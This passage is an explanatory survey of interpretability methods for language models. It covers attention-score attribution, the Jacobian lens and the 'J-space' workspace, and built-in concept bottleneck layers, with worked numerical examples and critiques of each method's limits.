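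However, using neurons makes concepts harder to name. On addition problems, one neuron contributed to the answer almost exactly when the sum ended in 1 (AUROC 0.999), but its automatically generated description was about the word "and" before lists. The researchers discovered its role only because they could label every problem by the last digit of its answer. Nobody has labels that good for a concept such as "answer politely".

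### Explaining where the model attends

The antonym graph also lacked its most interesting step, in which the antonym features helped turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attended. The method fixes attention weights in advance, so the graph could show what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to this case four months later. Before an attention head divides its weight among tokens, it computes a score for each pair of tokens. If features describe both activations, the score is

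score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (v_i · W v_j) + remaining terms

where f_i is the activity of feature i at the token that receives information, g_j is the activity of feature j at the token that supplies it, v_i and v_j are their directions, and W belongs to the head. The remaining terms contain constants and reconstruction errors. For example, if "opposite" has activity 2 at the last token, "adjective" has activity 3 at "petit", and their interaction in some head is 0.5, this pair adds 2 · 3 · 0.5 = 3 to the score.

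Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a link in the graph. Information can pass between two distant features through a great many chains of heads, so they train a sparse autoencoder after every layer, which limits each link to a single layer. But this makes effects through the second networks nonlinear, and a link may be accurate only for the prompt under study.

In the French sentence, a small group of attention heads carried the link from "small" to "large". The heads' scores were influenced by "opposite" features at the last token and "adjective" features at the word supplying the information. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku became much less likely to write "grand" and began to predict "petit" (small), "peu" (little) or "faible" (weak). This is a good removal test because the predictions stayed in French and related to smallness,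 so the intervention didn't simply disrupt the model. It also didn't require inserting synonym features at six times their usual activity.

The method explains the score for a pair of tokens, but a head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores, but have to look by hand for cases where competition between tokens matters. Error terms also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that features for a correct answer directed attention to "1945", but error terms hid much of how the model had recognised the answer as correct.

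Other researchers have worked on the same gap. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, present ways to identify the features that tokens exchange and that cause a head to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which heads match tokens into a few interpretable components. Luger, Kamath and colleagues' *HeadVis* (2026) lets researchers study how a head behaves across many texts, which should help them tell a general "opposite" head from one that has this role in a single prompt. But these advances are not yet standard. In March 2026, *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, still fixed the attention weights in its graphs. Its developers also tried to train directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable.

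### The J-space

A graph must be rebuilt for every prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked instead for representations that a model can use in many contexts. They started from a neuroscience theory that most brain processes work separately, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many processes can read. People can report this information in words, so the researchers searched for activations that make a language model likely to say particular words, immediately or later.

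Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. For each layer ℓ, they calculate the average effect of a change in the residual stream on the residual stream in the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all token positions t, and the same or later positions t′. To read an activation h, they apply this matrix and then the model's usual conversion into word probabilities:

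lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the vector and W_U gives each token a score.

To see why J_ℓ is needed, suppose the final layer uses the first number of an activation for "French" and the second for "cloud", while an earlier layer stores them in the opposite order. An earlier activation of (1, 3) contains more "French" than "cloud", but reading it in the final layer's order would suggest the reverse. Here J_ℓ swaps the two numbers to give (3, 1), which is in the final layer's order.

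Averaging over many prompts should mostly cancel effects specific to one context, leaving the words that a representation generally makes the model more likely to produce. For example, a change that represents French might raise the probability of "nuage" in a sentence about clouds and of "livre" in another prompt. Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, and the J-space consists of activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, with no negative weights. The permitted number of vectors is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers tried several.

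#### Instructions in the J-space

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While it wrote the numbers, the J-lens gave words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done". The words about introspection are weak evidence that the model followed that part of the request, because a prompt that only mentioned introspection would also produce such words. "Halfway" is more informative because it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer and describes the model's progress through the task.

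The model could also fail to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, and the J-lens then gave "damn". Something similar happened with the steering vectors for banned words. A list of words also would not distinguish "Answer in French" from "Do not answer in French" if "French" appeared for both.

Researchers tested whether the model uses the J-space by changing it. In the narrowest tests, they swapped the amounts of two J-lens vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They also suppressed the entire J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, the model could still speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost the ability to do more complex reasoning. J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, so size alone is unlikely to explain their effect.

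Anthropic also reports that when "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A J-lens vector is named for its effect on the output, so if adding the "France" vector made the model say "France", that would confirm only that the lens works. The model's use of the vector to find "Paris" or "euro" is better evidence that the vector represents the country. A similar experiment for a task concept would replace "opposite" with "synonym" in the J-space and check whether the model then gives synonyms of words that the lens was never used to select.

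In another test, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, although it had not been trained directly on that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. This supports a causal connection between what a model is ready to say and how it acts. However, a general disposition towards honesty is different from following a request to use three bullet points in the next reply. If a model can still write fluent, grammatical text without the J-space, it may also be able to follow some simple format instructions. Running IFEval with the J-space suppressed could test this.

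In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses phrases such as "the language of Molière", although an extension covers some longer expressions. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few they turn into predictions of the next word. So researchers may be able to read the instruction's effect on the middle layers without seeing how the model got there from the words of the request.

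Outside scrutiny has so far been limited. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers, and the original report changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful criticism but not an independent replication, and it mainly addresses consciousness, which an account of instruction following doesn't have to settle. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces the lens on a small scale in an open model. Outsiders can check the method this way, but they can't repeat the interventions on Claude because its weights are not public.

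### Building concepts into the model

Instead of searching for concepts in a finished model, developers can train a model that has to use them. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe such a model from their company, Guide Labs. They place a "concept module" between the last layer and the conversion into word scores. The module turns the final activation h into the activities k_i of known concepts, which have labels such as "legal" or "politeness", and the activities u_j of unknown concepts, which have none. Each activity lies between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned direction, K_i or U_j, and the module builds a new activation from them:

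h̄ = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j

The model never uses h directly to choose a word. If w_y is the direction for token y, the token's score is

score(y) = Σ k_i (K_i · w_y) + Σ u_j (U_j · w_y)

This guarantees that the contributions of all concepts at this step add up exactly to the score, with no error terms. A researcher can also set a concept to zero and calculate the immediate effect on every token.

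Suppose a model is asked to translate "cloud" into French and must choose between "nuage" and "cloud". In this invented example, the known concept "French" has an activity of 0.9. Each unit of activity along its direction adds 4 to the score of "nuage" and subtracts 1 from the score of "cloud".

| Contribution | "nuage" | "cloud" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "French" | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Known concept "weather" | 4.0 | 4.0 |
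| Unknown concepts | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.6 | 4.1 |

"French" accounts for 4.5 of the 6.5 points by which "nuage" leads. If the researcher sets "French" to zero, "nuage" still leads by 7.0 to 5.0. The unknown concepts also favour the French word, but the researcher can't tell from the sum whether they represent the language, a habit of translating, or something else.

This could be a serious gap, because there are typically far more unknown concepts than known ones. Training also encourages the unknown part to reproduce whatever is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. If it did this perfectly and the known concepts matched their labels, h̄ would equal h, and the bottleneck would remove no information. In principle, the directions of all the known concepts could shrink to zero. The unknown part could then predict the words by itself, while the known activities still matched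 their labels without affecting the output.

Ismail and colleagues add a penalty for correlations between the known and unknown parts, but this wouldn't prevent that outcome, since a part that is always zero correlates with nothing. They do report that known concepts have focused effects on particular words and that removing some of them removes unwanted content, so the concepts evidently affect the output in practice. Models with the module also scored close to models without it on five standard benchmarks, and the accuracy of concept detection changed little as the models grew. These are the company's own evaluations, and its sample outputs come from a base model not trained to follow instructions.

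Even a perfect account of the last step would leave most of the request unexplained, because ordinary transformer layers before the module determine from "Translate this into French" that "French" should be active. The developers trace concepts back to input words with integrated gradients, a method that estimates each word's influence by gradually replacing a neutral input with the real one. These estimates are not exact, unlike the final sum. Changing a concept in the module also can't change how the model processed the source sentence, as with steering in SAIF's last layer.

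Nor does the design guarantee that a concept means what its name says. Guide Labs labels passages, not individual words. If p_t is the probability that the model assigns to a concept at token t, the training objective uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_t)

If the model assigns a concept a probability of 3% at every token in a 100-token passage, the probability for the whole passage is P = 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The model would closely match the label "French" without identifying any French words. It could also match the label by putting all the activity on one full stop. Because the label only constrains P for the whole passage, it doesn't ensure that the activity at each word is accurate enough to explain that word.

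The same question applies to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), which adds a layer to models for both text classification and text generation. Each neuron in the layer is trained to learn one concept that people can understand, and the method scales to classification datasets of over 500,000 texts without asking GPT-4 to label the concepts. Training a neuron on a chosen concept gives a stronger basis for naming it than inspecting it after training and guessing. But the neuron learns whatever best predicts the concept's label, which may be something that usually accompanies the concept. If most French texts in the data were recipes, a neuron called "French" could partly respond to cooking.

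The labels can also be wrong. Labels from language models vary in reliability, so Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the uncertainty of each label and account for it in training. Their work concerns classification, and even a neuron with an accurate label may respond to other things. A concept called "French" in a built-in layer therefore needs the same tests as a feature found afterwards.
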